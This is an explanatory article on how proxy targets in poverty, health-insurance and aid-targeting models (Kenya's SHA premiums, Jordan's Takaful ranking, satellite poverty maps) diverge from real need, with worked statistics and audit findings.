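# Proxy objective failures in AI systems used for poverty, health and agriculture

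## How a need becomes a number that a system optimises

Governments, aid agencies and lenders in poorer countries use predictive systems to help decide who gets cash, credit, medical attention or an insurance payout. They do this mostly because they lack direct facts. A farmer or a street trader has no payslip, and interviewing every household about its spending would use up much of the money a programme has to give away. So an agency picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, and builds a model around it. The proxy might be a household's spending, a borrower's repayments or the number of phone calls mothers answer.

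Some of these models are neural networks, and others are simple formulas. A proxy means test, for instance, estimates a household's living standard from visible traits such as roof material, assets and family size, using a formula that an ordinary regression can produce. A proxy objective failure happens when a system does well on the measured quantity but still fails the people the agency built it for. A simple formula can fail in the same way as a large network if both are optimised for the same wrong quantity.

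### Five links, and an invented cash programme

Consider a hypothetical government programme with money to support 200 of the 1,000 households in a dry farming district. Its stated purpose is to keep families fed in the lean months before harvest. Achieving that purpose takes five steps. The programme must first express the need as a target variable, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. It must then find training data for that target, use the data to produce a prediction, and apply a decision rule that turns the prediction into an action. Finally, the action must change something in people's lives.

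Officials who want to reduce hunger in the lean months may target yearly consumption instead, because seasonal hunger is hard to record. Consumption is the value of what a household uses in a period, and it is the usual survey measure of poverty where incomes go unrecorded. But a family that has a decent harvest and runs out of food four months later looks comfortable on the yearly figure. An asset index would be even cheaper to collect. It scores a household on its possessions and housing, so it measures accumulated wealth, and a family with a good score keeps it even if its crop failed last week.

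Convenience influences the choice of target. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn fuzzy concepts into targets. They wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, portable, affordable and predictable, and when a candidate fell short on one of these, they would swap it for another. None of them worked on cash transfers, but a team in that field could also choose a target because a model predicts it well, which is not evidence that the target tracks need.

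Even when the target is well chosen, the training data can misrepresent it. Surveyors may have come just after harvest, kept to villages near the road and missed the herding families. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats this as selection bias, where the data differ systematically from the full population, and distinguishes it from label bias, where the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the one that matters. Earlier decisions also affect the data. If last year's food aid went to the forty worst-off families, the survey may have found them eating adequately, and a model fitted to that survey will link their traits to adequate consumption. A programme that relies on the model could then drop those families. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises work by Coston and colleagues that showed why risk under past decisions can differ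 from risk under a new one.

The formula then calculates an estimate for each household from its roof, its goats and its number of children. Two households that match on all three get the same estimate, even if the main earner in one has been in hospital since spring.

The decision rule may be a cut-off, a ranking or a price (Kenya's public health insurance turns a household score into a premium). Our district could pay everyone whose predicted consumption falls below a poverty line, or the 200 households with the lowest predictions. These are different policies, as the counts below show.

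A correct decision can still fail to help a family if the money is sent by phone and they don't have one, or if it arrives after the harvest. Need also differs from treatment effect, the change in a person's outcome that the programme causes, so ranking people by need ranks them by benefit only if those in greater need also gain more. An elderly couple two days' walk from a market may have the lowest consumption in the district but get little out of cash, when a grain delivery would have helped them a great deal.

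### Three faults that look alike from outside

When a hungry family gets nothing, the system may have the wrong target, predict the right target inaccurately, or use a decision rule that weighs errors badly. Each problem has a different remedy. If the target is wrong, the system needs to predict a different quantity, whereas inaccurate predictions call for better data or a better model. If the decision rule is at fault, moving the cut-off may be enough.

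A model can be very good at predicting the wrong target. The standard example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The score was meant to predict complex health needs, but the model predicted health care costs. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. The health system in the study automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and at that cut-off Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients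 getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The fifth link was also involved. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, which requires estimating treatment effects. They assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, so they only had to predict who would be sickest.

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this mechanism as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The usual check on a model compares its predictions with recorded outcomes, so if the recorded outcome is cost, a model that predicts cost well passes.

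More data may not help either. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that adding a variable can improve the prediction of a proxy and worsen the prediction of the real outcome. Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime, but the argument also applies to medical spending. If two patients had identical bills last year, but one lives next to the hospital and the other a day's travel away, the distant patient has probably been sicker, since it took more illness to produce the same bill. Yet distance also holds down next year's bill, so a model that includes distance will correctly predict lower spending for that patient, and anyone who reads the prediction as need will be more wrong than before. The general condition is that, with the model's other inputs held fixed, the extra variable correlates with the proxy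 and the true outcome in opposite directions. Where the proxy is only the true outcome plus independent noise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues find that more information does generally help.

### Why the poorest look less poor than they are

Even if yearly consumption is the right thing for the district to predict, the formula's predictions will still be too high for households that consume the least and too low for those that consume the most. Statisticians call this shrinkage toward the mean. It happens even when the data are accurate and the code is correct.

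Write y for a household's true consumption (in logarithms, as is usual), ŷ for the model's prediction and e = y − ŷ for the error. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. At that point the errors have no correlation left with the predictions; if they had any, adjusting the coefficients would reduce the errors further. It follows that

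Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + e) = Var(ŷ).

The slope from regressing predictions on true values is therefore

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in consumption that the predictions explain. So for households whose true value is y, and taking the relationship to be a straight line, the average prediction is

mean + R² × (y − mean).

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, reach the same slope by way of the full matrix algebra.

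If a model predicts log consumption with an R² of 0.5, a household two standard deviations below the mean gets, on average, a prediction only one standard deviation below it. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, the model overstates that household's log consumption by 0.6, which means it overstates consumption by a factor of about 1.8 (e^0.6). In a district where the typical person lives on $3 a day, the model would predict about $1.65 per person for a family living on 90 cents each.

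Lee and Chen point out that the method's predictions are unbiased among households with the same visible traits, but not among households with the same true consumption, which is the group that matters for a programme for the poor. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the same pull towards the average in machine-learning models that estimate wealth. They explain it as hedging. When a case looks extreme and the training data contain few like it, a prediction nearer the average keeps the expected error down. They add that a high R² does not remove the effect. By the formula above, even with an R² of 0.8, the prediction for our 90-cent family would be about 27% too high.

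How this affects people depends on the decision rule. In this example, the 200 households with the lowest true consumption count as poor, and the poverty line is just above them. The table shows the expected counts when R² is 0.5 and both log consumption and the errors are normally distributed.

| Of 1,000 households | Pay the 200 lowest predictions | Pay everyone predicted below the line |
|---|---|---|
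| Poor, paid | 114 | 78 |
| Poor, not paid (exclusion error) | 86 | 122 |
| Not poor, paid (inclusion error) | 86 | 39 |
| Not poor, not paid | 714 | 761 |

The exclusion error rate is the share of people who should qualify but whom the system leaves out. It is 43% under the ranking (86 of 200) and 61% under the line (122 of 200). An inclusion error is a household that is selected but should not qualify, and its rate depends on the denominator. The 86 households wrongly paid under the ranking are 43% of those paid but only 11% of those that are not poor. Both figures are valid, so the same programme can look badly or well targeted depending on which one its evaluators report.

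Both columns use the same model. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the predictions, so it doesn't harm a ranking, whose mistakes come from ordinary scatter. It does matter with a fixed line, because the model places only 117 households below a line that 200 are really under, and 83 payments go unspent. Errors in the survey data seem to follow a similar pattern. *A very poor means test?* finds that misreported consumption raises targeting errors by 10 to 34% when officials use the $1.25-a-day poverty line, but makes little difference when they take the bottom 30%.

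Pettersson and colleagues stretch their predictions back out by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the slope. This suits their purpose, which is to estimate a programme's average effect, but it adds no information about individual households. In our district, the stretched predictions would put 276 households below the line, because dividing by 0.5 also doubles the random errors.

The table also shows how choosing a rule by accuracy can weigh errors badly. The line classifies 839 households correctly and the ranking 828, so someone choosing on accuracy would pick the line, even though it misses 36 more poor families. Accuracy treats a missed poor family and a wasted payment as equally bad. An agency that thought the missed family four times worse should pay any household with more than a one-in-five chance of being poor, which here means about 364 households. The budget covers only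 200, so the treasury has in effect decided how much worse a missed family is than a wasted payment.

### Goodhart's law

Everything described so far can happen without anyone reacting to the system. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people rely on a measure. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities start using it as a means of control. The term now covers a family of effects, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

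Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and is unavoidable, because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If surveyors ask about a single day's meals and the programme pays whoever ate least, some of the money goes to families who were having a bad day. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. People per room may track poverty across ordinary homes, for example, while the most crowded addresses are hostels full of wage earners. In causal Goodhart, the authority's own intervention breaks the relationship. If a ministry hands out metal roofs because they predict higher consumption, households' scores rise but their meals stay the same. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as households that learn a motorbike would disqualify them and move theirs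 to a relative's yard.

How much damage the regressional form can do depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Goodhart's law is very weak if the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, but if the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and optimising the measure harder makes the outcome worse. Something like this could happen in our district if clerks entered lost survey pages as zeros, because the lowest scores would then belong mainly to blank forms.

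The American cost score doesn't fit any of the four very neatly, because cost was a poor proxy for illness even before anyone used it to select patients. The closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where a metric responds to something besides the goal, as spending responds to access to care as well as to sickness. Goodhart's law is usually not the right explanation for a target that was wrong from the outset, though it is often the first explanation people give when a proxy goes wrong.

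### When to call it a proxy failure

The term "proxy failure" is useful only when it is limited to cases with a stated need, an optimised quantity, and evidence that the two diverged. Obermeyer and colleagues documented all three. The score was meant to reflect health needs, the model was trained to predict cost, and medical records showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. A model that predicts the right quantity poorly is not a proxy failure, however much harm it does. A plausible account of how a proxy might mislead is not enough either, without evidence that it did.

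Evidence about whether a proxy tracks the need is hard to get, because it has to come from a measure of the need that does not depend on the proxy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a statistical check on whether an algorithm predicts its intended construct, and treats failure as a sign that the problem formulation needs work, whatever a fairness evaluation shows. But agencies use proxies because they lack good measures of the need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes things that cannot be observed, such as true criminal behaviour, from things that are measurable in principle but hard to measure in practice, such as detailed health needs. Hunger before the harvest can be measured. A few hundred interviews in the right month would show whether the district's payments were reaching hungry people.

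## Household scores in Kenya's health insurance and Jordan's cash transfers

Kenya and Jordan each score households with a proxy means test, whose weights come from a national household survey. Kenya uses the score to set what informal workers pay for public health insurance, while Jordan uses it to rank poor families and choose which ones receive a monthly cash transfer.

### Origins at the World Bank

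Chile has scored households since 1980. A social worker fills in a form about a family's location, housing, schooling and work, and the total score determines whether the family qualifies for cash transfers and housing or water subsidies. In the 1990s, economists at the World Bank turned this practice into a general statistical method. In their 1995 working paper, *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, Grosh and Baker began with the problem that officials who asked people what they earned could rarely check the answers. In Belize, hospital clerks put nearly every patient in a very low fee category, though few households with even one earner belonged in it.

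Grosh and Baker took a 1989 survey of about 4,000 Jamaican households and fitted a regression of consumption per head on location, housing, family characteristics and durable goods. They set the poverty line so that the poorest 30% of people counted as poor, and selected everyone whose predicted consumption fell below it. The fullest version of the formula missed 41% of the poor, and 34% of the benefits went to people who were not poor. Grosh and Baker still thought targeting was worthwhile. Before any transfer, Jamaica's score was 0.047 on a poverty index that gives extra weight to the deepest poverty. An equal payment to everyone lowered the score to 0.043, while spending the same budget on the selected people lowered it to 0.033.

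They acknowledged that "strictly speaking, OLS [ordinary least squares] is inappropriate for predicting poverty", because minimising squared errors is a different mathematical problem from minimising poverty. They used it anyway because it copes with many variables and policymakers know it. When they fitted the regression to only the poorest half of the population, it missed just 13% of the poor. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the test also left out the richer half of the country, and 60% of the people who remained were poor. An agency could hope for a similar result only if better-off people did not apply.

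All of these simulations were about who should receive a benefit. Kenya took the same kind of formula and used it to write bills.

### From 43 traits to a monthly premium

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024. Under the old fund, employers deducted contributions from salaries, and informal workers could join for a flat KSh500 a month. Registration is now compulsory, and every household is supposed to pay 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct this from salaried workers' wages, but the other 83% of the workforce have no reliable income records, so the authority has to estimate what they earn.

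Applicants, often with a volunteer health worker's help, fill in an online form about such things as their toilet, their roof and whether the household owns a radio. A linear regression weights and adds up 43 variables from the answers to predict the logarithm of the household's consumption per head. The weights come from a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households, with separate sets for urban and rural households. (Grosh and Baker had tried separate weights in Jamaica and found too little gain to justify the trouble.) The authority treats the predicted consumption as income and charges 2.75% of it.

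Households with a predicted income below about KSh10,900 a month all pay the minimum premium, so errors don't change the premium when both true and predicted income are below that level. Above it, the premium is proportional to predicted income, so predicting twice a household's true income doubles its premium.

Kenya's government published the formula in its official gazette in March 2024 without saying which household traits went into it. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes how reporters asked for the details, got no answer and complained to the ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond. In November 2025 the authority released the list of variables and named the survey, but did not release the weights.

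### Rebuilding the formula

Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published an audit of the household scores used in Kenya's health insurance in May 2026. Lighthouse Reports obtained the survey from Kenya's statistics bureau and matched the 43 variables to its questions. The team fitted separate regressions for urban and rural households, using 80% of each group, and tested them on the remaining 20% by comparing predicted consumption with the consumption recorded in the survey.

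R² was 0.66 among urban households and 0.46 among rural ones. The estimates again shrank toward the mean. They were about right for 16% of the poorest households and too high for 80%, and they were too low for more than 60% of the richest. If consumption varied as much as we assumed earlier for the invented district, the estimate for a rural household two standard deviations below the mean would be about 1.9 times its actual consumption, and for an urban one about 1.5 times.

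The newsrooms also computed an exclusion error. The model placed 39% of the households in the poorest 40% above that group, and it misplaced more than half of those in the poorest quarter. Grosh and Baker's Jamaican formula had missed 38.6% with the same cutoff, so Kenya's result is about what the method's early promoters would have predicted. But the misplaced Kenyan households are billed more rather than excluded, and the error rate doesn't show how much more.

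An elderly farmer and his wife surveyed in Murang'a County live in a house of brick and iron sheets, drink rainwater, and told the surveyors that they sometimes skip meals because they don't have enough food. They also have a covered toilet and a radio, and he completed a year of vocational school. Partly because of those three things, their premium under the rebuilt model would be more than two and a half times the correct amount.

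Kenyan households with electricity or secondary schooling tend to have higher consumption, so the formula raises its estimate for every household that has either, including poor ones. Poor households with an electricity connection are therefore more likely to be misclassified than poor households without one. Poor households in better-off counties and those made up mostly of women are also more likely to be misclassified.

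The audit has limits. The newsrooms did not have the official weights, so they tested a reconstruction, and the authority may clean or adjust its predictions in ways it did not disclose. They tested it on survey answers, whereas real applicants fill in the form themselves and may misreport, although the authority says it tries to draw values from government databases. They also did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums, so the results can't show that another method would do better. In the audit's favour, the R² values resemble those in a working paper on a similar model, written by at least one researcher who had worked on the early system, and academics at Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed the replication.

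Most of the error the audit measured comes from predicting a sensible target inaccurately. The target also differs from what a family can afford in a given month, though the evidence for that comes from individual stories. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living until she broke her leg in a fall. Friends helped her make a first payment, but she had no work and could not keep up the premiums while she still needed treatment.

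### Who should bear the errors

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the early design for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the health ministry with American aid money. He told Africa Uncensored that the designers knew the formula would make mistakes and had to choose between classifying poor households correctly, which would undercharge some rich ones, and classifying rich households correctly, which would overcharge more of the poor. By his account, the government chose to get the rich right. He said a rich person whom the system classifies as poor "will never own up", but a poor person who is billed too much has a reason to appeal.

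This reasoning about incentives is sound enough, but it makes the whole design depend on appeals. A family has to recognise that its bill is wrong without knowing the weights behind it, and it may need care in the meantime. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant in a poor part of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. The disclosed formula also falls short for rich households, since the rebuilt version underestimates most of the richest ones. A plain regression has no setting that favours the rich or the poor. The designers would have had to shift the predictions or weight the errors differently, and nothing the authority released mentions such a step.

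The authority hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model. At the end of September 2024, days before the rollout, IDinsight reported that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The 2021 survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since the fieldwork. The consultants wrote that without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people could pay.

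No new national data existed, so IDinsight proposed a workaround using two models. The first would sort households into low, middle and high income, and the second would place them in a narrower band within their tier. Fixed rules would then override some results. For instance, a household whose head was retired or not working would go straight into the KSh5,000–10,000 band. The consultants, who had carried out their own survey, estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but they declined to guarantee an overall improvement.

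The newsrooms built this two-step version and ran it on the 2021 survey. It put 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the plain regression, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. I don't think this refutes IDinsight's estimate, because the consultants considered that survey outdated and thought it had too few poor households.

One source told Africa Uncensored that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had both warned that the tool would work poorly for people with irregular earnings. An unnamed engineer who helped build the model said that, as revenue estimates came in, the government asked whether the model could have "a higher yield so that people contribute more". This is one person's account, and it leaves open whether anyone changed the model in response. If someone did, the system would have begun to optimise for revenue instead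 of ability to pay, and nobody could detect the change from a reconstruction that lacked the official weights.

### The authority's defence

The authority responded within days in a statement reported by Nairobi Leo. It mainly argues that the old fund was worse for the poor. Under that fund, an informal worker earning KSh10,000 a month paid KSh500, or 5% of income, while someone earning KSh1 million paid KSh1,700, or 0.17%. The authority says the single rate of 2.75% ends this disparity, and that 54% of formally employed contributors now pay less. It describes proxy means testing as a recognised practice also used in Colombia and Indonesia, and says it consulted universities, research institutions and development partners on the design. It also says some of the criticism concerns parts of the model that are still under development and do not affect current bills.

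In its statement, the authority also says it guards against overestimates by grouping households into bands, charging the lowest rate in each band and using the lower bound of each household's estimate. Anyone who still disagrees can appeal, and the authority promises shorter reviews and clearer decisions. According to its figures, reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), 92% of informal households are assessed at KSh850 a month or less, with 45% of all those assessed in the KSh300–500 band and 47% in the KSh501–850 band.

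The point about the old fund is strong, but it holds only if the predictions are roughly right. If the model correctly predicts the income of the worker on KSh10,000, he or she now pays the KSh300 minimum, or 3% of income. If it predicts KSh20,000, the premium is KSh550, or 5.5% of the worker's actual income, which is more than the old fund charged. The band figures don't show whether households can afford their premiums either, because a premium can be low in shillings and still too high for the household that has to pay it. By the authority's numbers, more than half of the assessed households owe more than the old KSh500. A health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers get a premium of KSh650, which implies a predicted income of at least KSh23,600 a month. For her clients below the poverty line, that premium can take a tenth of their income or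 more.

The newsrooms could not see later adjustments such as the lower-bound rule. If the authority applies the rule consistently, real overcharges are smaller than those in the audit. The rule also fits poorly with Khaoya's account, since a lower bound favours the household over the fund. The authority could resolve this by publishing its weights and adjustments.

### Registered members and paying members

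President William Ruto told parliament on 18 November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered. Registration only means that a person is in the system. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) cites the authority's report for the period to 31 March 2026, which lists 30.13 million registered people and 4.78 million active contributors. The registered total includes dependants, so the share who pay is better measured against the 16.81 million principal members, of whom about 28% were paying.

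Informal workers make up 12.6 million of those principal members, and few of them seem to pay. Earlier, when registrations stood at 26 million, the authority counted 890,000 informal contributors and 4 million salaried ones, according to Radio Generation's *26 million Kenyans registered under SHA as authority reviews fraudulent claims*. If the informal figure has not changed much, about 7% of informal members contribute. The old fund had 7.1 million active contributors out of 16.2 million members, according to Africa Check's *Kenya's President Ruto inflates wins on controversial health plan sign-ups* (2025), though the two schemes count people somewhat differently.

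Some of this has causes other than the formula. Informal workers could stay out of the old fund, but the new law registers them whether or not they want insurance. Some hospitals also say the authority owes them large sums, which gives members reason to doubt that their cover will work. Still, people without active cover or private insurance risk large hospital bills or being refused treatment, so a premium that a family cannot afford can leave it without the protection the reform promised.

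By law, the government pays the premium for households too poor to pay anything, and officials also identify these households by proxy means test. An earlier subsidy, which began in 2020/21, shows that the alternatives have problems too. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) reports that some counties used a proxy means test while others relied on community leaders, and that local politicians in some places steered the lists toward their supporters. Only 48% of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration. Stakeholders in the underlying study, *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* by Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, still worried that the new authority's test would exclude poor people and fail to capture what communities mean by poverty.

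The authority was still describing the original regression as its formula in November 2025, more than a year after IDinsight delivered an alternative. In May 2026 it promised to refine the tool as more household data came in. Two months later Ruto dropped a means-tested scheme for university funding, and a senator urged him to reconsider the health scheme too (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026). Africa Check's guide of 25 November 2026 still describes the same basic arrangement of a questionnaire, an income estimate and a 2.75% charge.

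### Jordan's ranking for a fixed budget

Jordan launched its Takaful cash transfer programme in 2019 with World Bank support. The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first removes applicants who fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian citizen as head of household. It then scores the rest and admits families from the poorest upward until the places run out. In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

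Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, official documents and meetings with the agency. At that time the score used 57 indicators. The agency refused to publish the full list or the weights, but it did explain some of the indicators. High electricity and water use counts against a family, on the theory that richer households consume more. But poor families in Amman often live in badly insulated flats and keep old appliances that use more power. A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one lowers its chances. In the village of al-Burbaita, where people use old cars to fetch water, one activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it makes the ownership records less accurate.

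Applicants have to report their income and living expenses, and the agency does not accept expenses more than about 20% above income. It introduced the limit after many applicants had claimed high expenses and no income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had got past the form by overstating their income or understating their expenses. But if the reported income is higher than the formula's estimate, the agency ranks the family on the reported figure, so overstating income to get the form accepted may lower the family's priority for aid.

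The agency counts only Jordanian members when it measures household size, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children. So a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as a household of one. Better data or a better regression would not fix this, because the error is in the official definition of a family.

The agency replied that, apart from new cars and businesses worth 3,000 dinars or more, no single indicator excludes anyone, and that about a quarter of beneficiaries own a car. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes, and repeated the case in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). That report estimates that Jordan's cash transfers covered 62% of the poor in 2021 and counts 220,000 recipient households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018. Human Rights Watch cites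 a much lower International Labour Organization figure of under a third of the officially poor. Neither figure measures how well the formula ranks people, since coverage depends mostly on the budget. Human Rights Watch's interviews can show how errors arise but not how common they are, and the organisation asked the government to publish its error rates.

The programme has since changed its formula and is now called the Unified Cash Transfer programme. Janz and Nimeh (2025) describe the current version in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*. A regression built on a 2017/18 survey predicts household income. The agency takes the higher of the predicted and reported figures and divides it by household size. The cut-off was meant to be 123 dinars per person a month but ended up at 119.2, partly for lack of money. A family with a score of 121 lost its place although its circumstances had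 not changed. Until summer 2024, the agency did not remove enrolled families whose circumstances improved.

Janz and Nimeh also compared families just on either side of the cut-off. After two years, children in recipient families were much more likely to be in school, and household heads were more likely to have work, mostly irregular work. Recipient families had less income apart from the transfer than non-recipients, and fewer of them had gained assets. Some families may have avoided buying things that would raise their score, but Janz and Nimeh could not test this, and most of the asset results disappeared when they used corrected data from September 2022 as the baseline. They also could not say whether the programme reduced poverty, because Jordan measures poverty by consumption, which the programme's registry does not record.

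### The same error as a price and as a rank

If a Jordanian family of five lives on 60 dinars per person a month and the formula estimates 110, the estimate is 83% too high, but the family is still under the cut-off and receives the full 100 dinars a month. If another family of five lives on 118 dinars per person and the formula estimates 120, the error is under 2%, but the family receives nothing. In Kenya, above the minimum premium, the first error would add 83% to a household's bill and the second less than 2%.

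If a formula overstated every income by a fifth, every Kenyan bill above the minimum would rise by a fifth. Jordan has a fixed number of places, so it would pay the same families as before, setting aside those ranked on their reported income. Kenya could therefore reduce overcharging by lowering its estimates for households near the bottom, if it accepted the loss of revenue. That change would not help Jordan, which needs a larger budget or information that separates poor families from slightly less poor ones.

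When a Kenyan household wins an appeal, the insurance fund loses some income, but no other household's bill goes up. Jordan has a fixed number of places, so a family that wins an appeal takes a place that another family would have had. Jordan's National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022.

Until 2021 Jordan used the score both to choose families and to set how much each one received. The agency told Human Rights Watch that it stopped using the score to set payments after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. Payments now depend mainly on household size.

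## Satellite poverty maps

Kenya and Jordan score each household from its own answers, whereas a satellite poverty map gives one estimate of living standards for a whole village or neighbourhood where households have not been surveyed. Maps are attractive mainly because surveys are expensive and rare. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a Demographic and Health Survey, a standard household survey in poorer countries, at $1.5 million to $2 million per country per year. It also cites a 2015 World Bank assessment that censuses and surveys were inadequate for tracking poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries.

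### How a map is made

Every map starts from a survey in which interviewers visit 20 to 30 households in each sampled village or neighbourhood, called a cluster, and record what people own. Researchers turn the answers into an asset index and average it over the cluster. One widely used version, the International Wealth Index, runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for a household with all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms.

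The researchers then collect satellite images of the land around each cluster and convert them into numbers. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) describes each image with about 4,000 numbers, produced by small filters with random, untrained weights. Other teams train a neural network on the images directly. Neither method links an image to a particular family's home, partly because the survey's publishers shift each cluster's coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside.

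Next, the team fits a model that predicts the asset index from the images. The usual objective is to minimise squared error, so these predictions also shrink toward the mean. Finally, the team runs the model on images of places that no survey reached. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on roughly 70,000 clusters in 38 African countries and used it to estimate wealth in 2021 for every populated part of the continent, in squares 6.72 km on a side.

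### Documented uses

Aiken and colleagues list Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi as countries where programmes used satellite maps to decide which areas would get social assistance. The programme in Togo used a map to select areas, then phone records to select people within them. For the other two countries, they cite reports on relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also cite two studies in East Africa that used imagery to measure whether a development programme had worked. *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction* (2022) still described practical applications as rare. Much of the activity since then has been research, such as the mapping of Indonesia and the Maldives described in Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis*.

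Few sources document harm to identified people from a deployed map. The studies discussed below measure errors against surveys that were not used to train the model, or simulate aid programmes. None identifies a village that went without aid because of a real programme's map. They can show how often a map would be wrong and which places would lose out, but so far no named person has complained about a satellite map, as people have about Kenya's premiums.

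### Assets and consumption in Sri Lanka

Most maps predict assets, but many programmes target low consumption. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) checked how well assets work as a proxy for consumption in Sri Lanka. They ranked the country's 331 divisional secretariats (local administrative areas) by an asset index they built from the 2012 census, then compared this ranking with official estimates of the share of people in each area whose consumption was below the poverty line.

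Only 17 of the 25 poorest areas by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets. A programme that targeted the 25 poorest areas by assets would therefore have missed eight of the 25 poorest by consumption, even with perfect asset data. Across all 331 areas, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.65. An area's position in the two rankings differed by an average of 13 percentile points at the extremes and 28 in the middle third.

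The consumption figures are estimates that combine a household survey with the census, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But the asset index comes from the same census, which should make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

Algama and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the asset ranking from satellite data and phone records. Their best models found 83% of the poorest quarter of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units, whereas picking the places that were darkest at night found 45%. The models matched the asset index well, but Algama and colleagues did not test them against consumption. They also warn that the 83% can't be combined with the 17 out of 25, because the two figures concern different units and cut-offs.

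Researchers have practical reasons to keep predicting assets. Demographic and Health Surveys record possessions but not spending, and possessions are easier to predict from satellite images. *A review of machine learning and satellite imagery for poverty prediction* (Hall, Dompae and colleagues, 2023) found that models of assets performed 17 percentage points better than models of income or consumption. *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa* (Tennant, Ru and colleagues) likewise reports that the maps have been less successful with consumption-based measures. Data scientists in other fields told Guerdan and Chancellor that they swapped prediction targets for similar reasons.

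The choice matters most when conditions change quickly. Kis-Katos, an economist at the University of Göttingen, and her co-authors note that existing models predict how wealth differs between places but not how it changes over time.

### Telling town from country

The 1,925 units that Algama and colleagues trained their Sri Lankan models to recognise as poor were all rural, so the models had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. The rank correlation with the asset index was 0.52 within towns and 0.76 in the countryside.

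Aiken and colleagues looked for this pattern in ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India, Peru and the United States. In each, they trained a model on three quarters of the surveyed areas, predicted wealth in the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. They measured wealth by an asset index in most countries, by estimated consumption in India and by income in the United States.

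| Areas compared | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Share of the poorest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 | 54–71% |
| Urban areas only | 0.51–0.74 | 46–65% |
| Rural areas only | 0.40–0.82 | 38–73% |

The ranges cover the ten countries. The last column comes from simulated programmes that paid the 20% of areas with the lowest predictions. Urban areas were harder to rank than rural areas in seven countries, and rural areas were harder in the other three. In every country, the correlation within at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national correlation.

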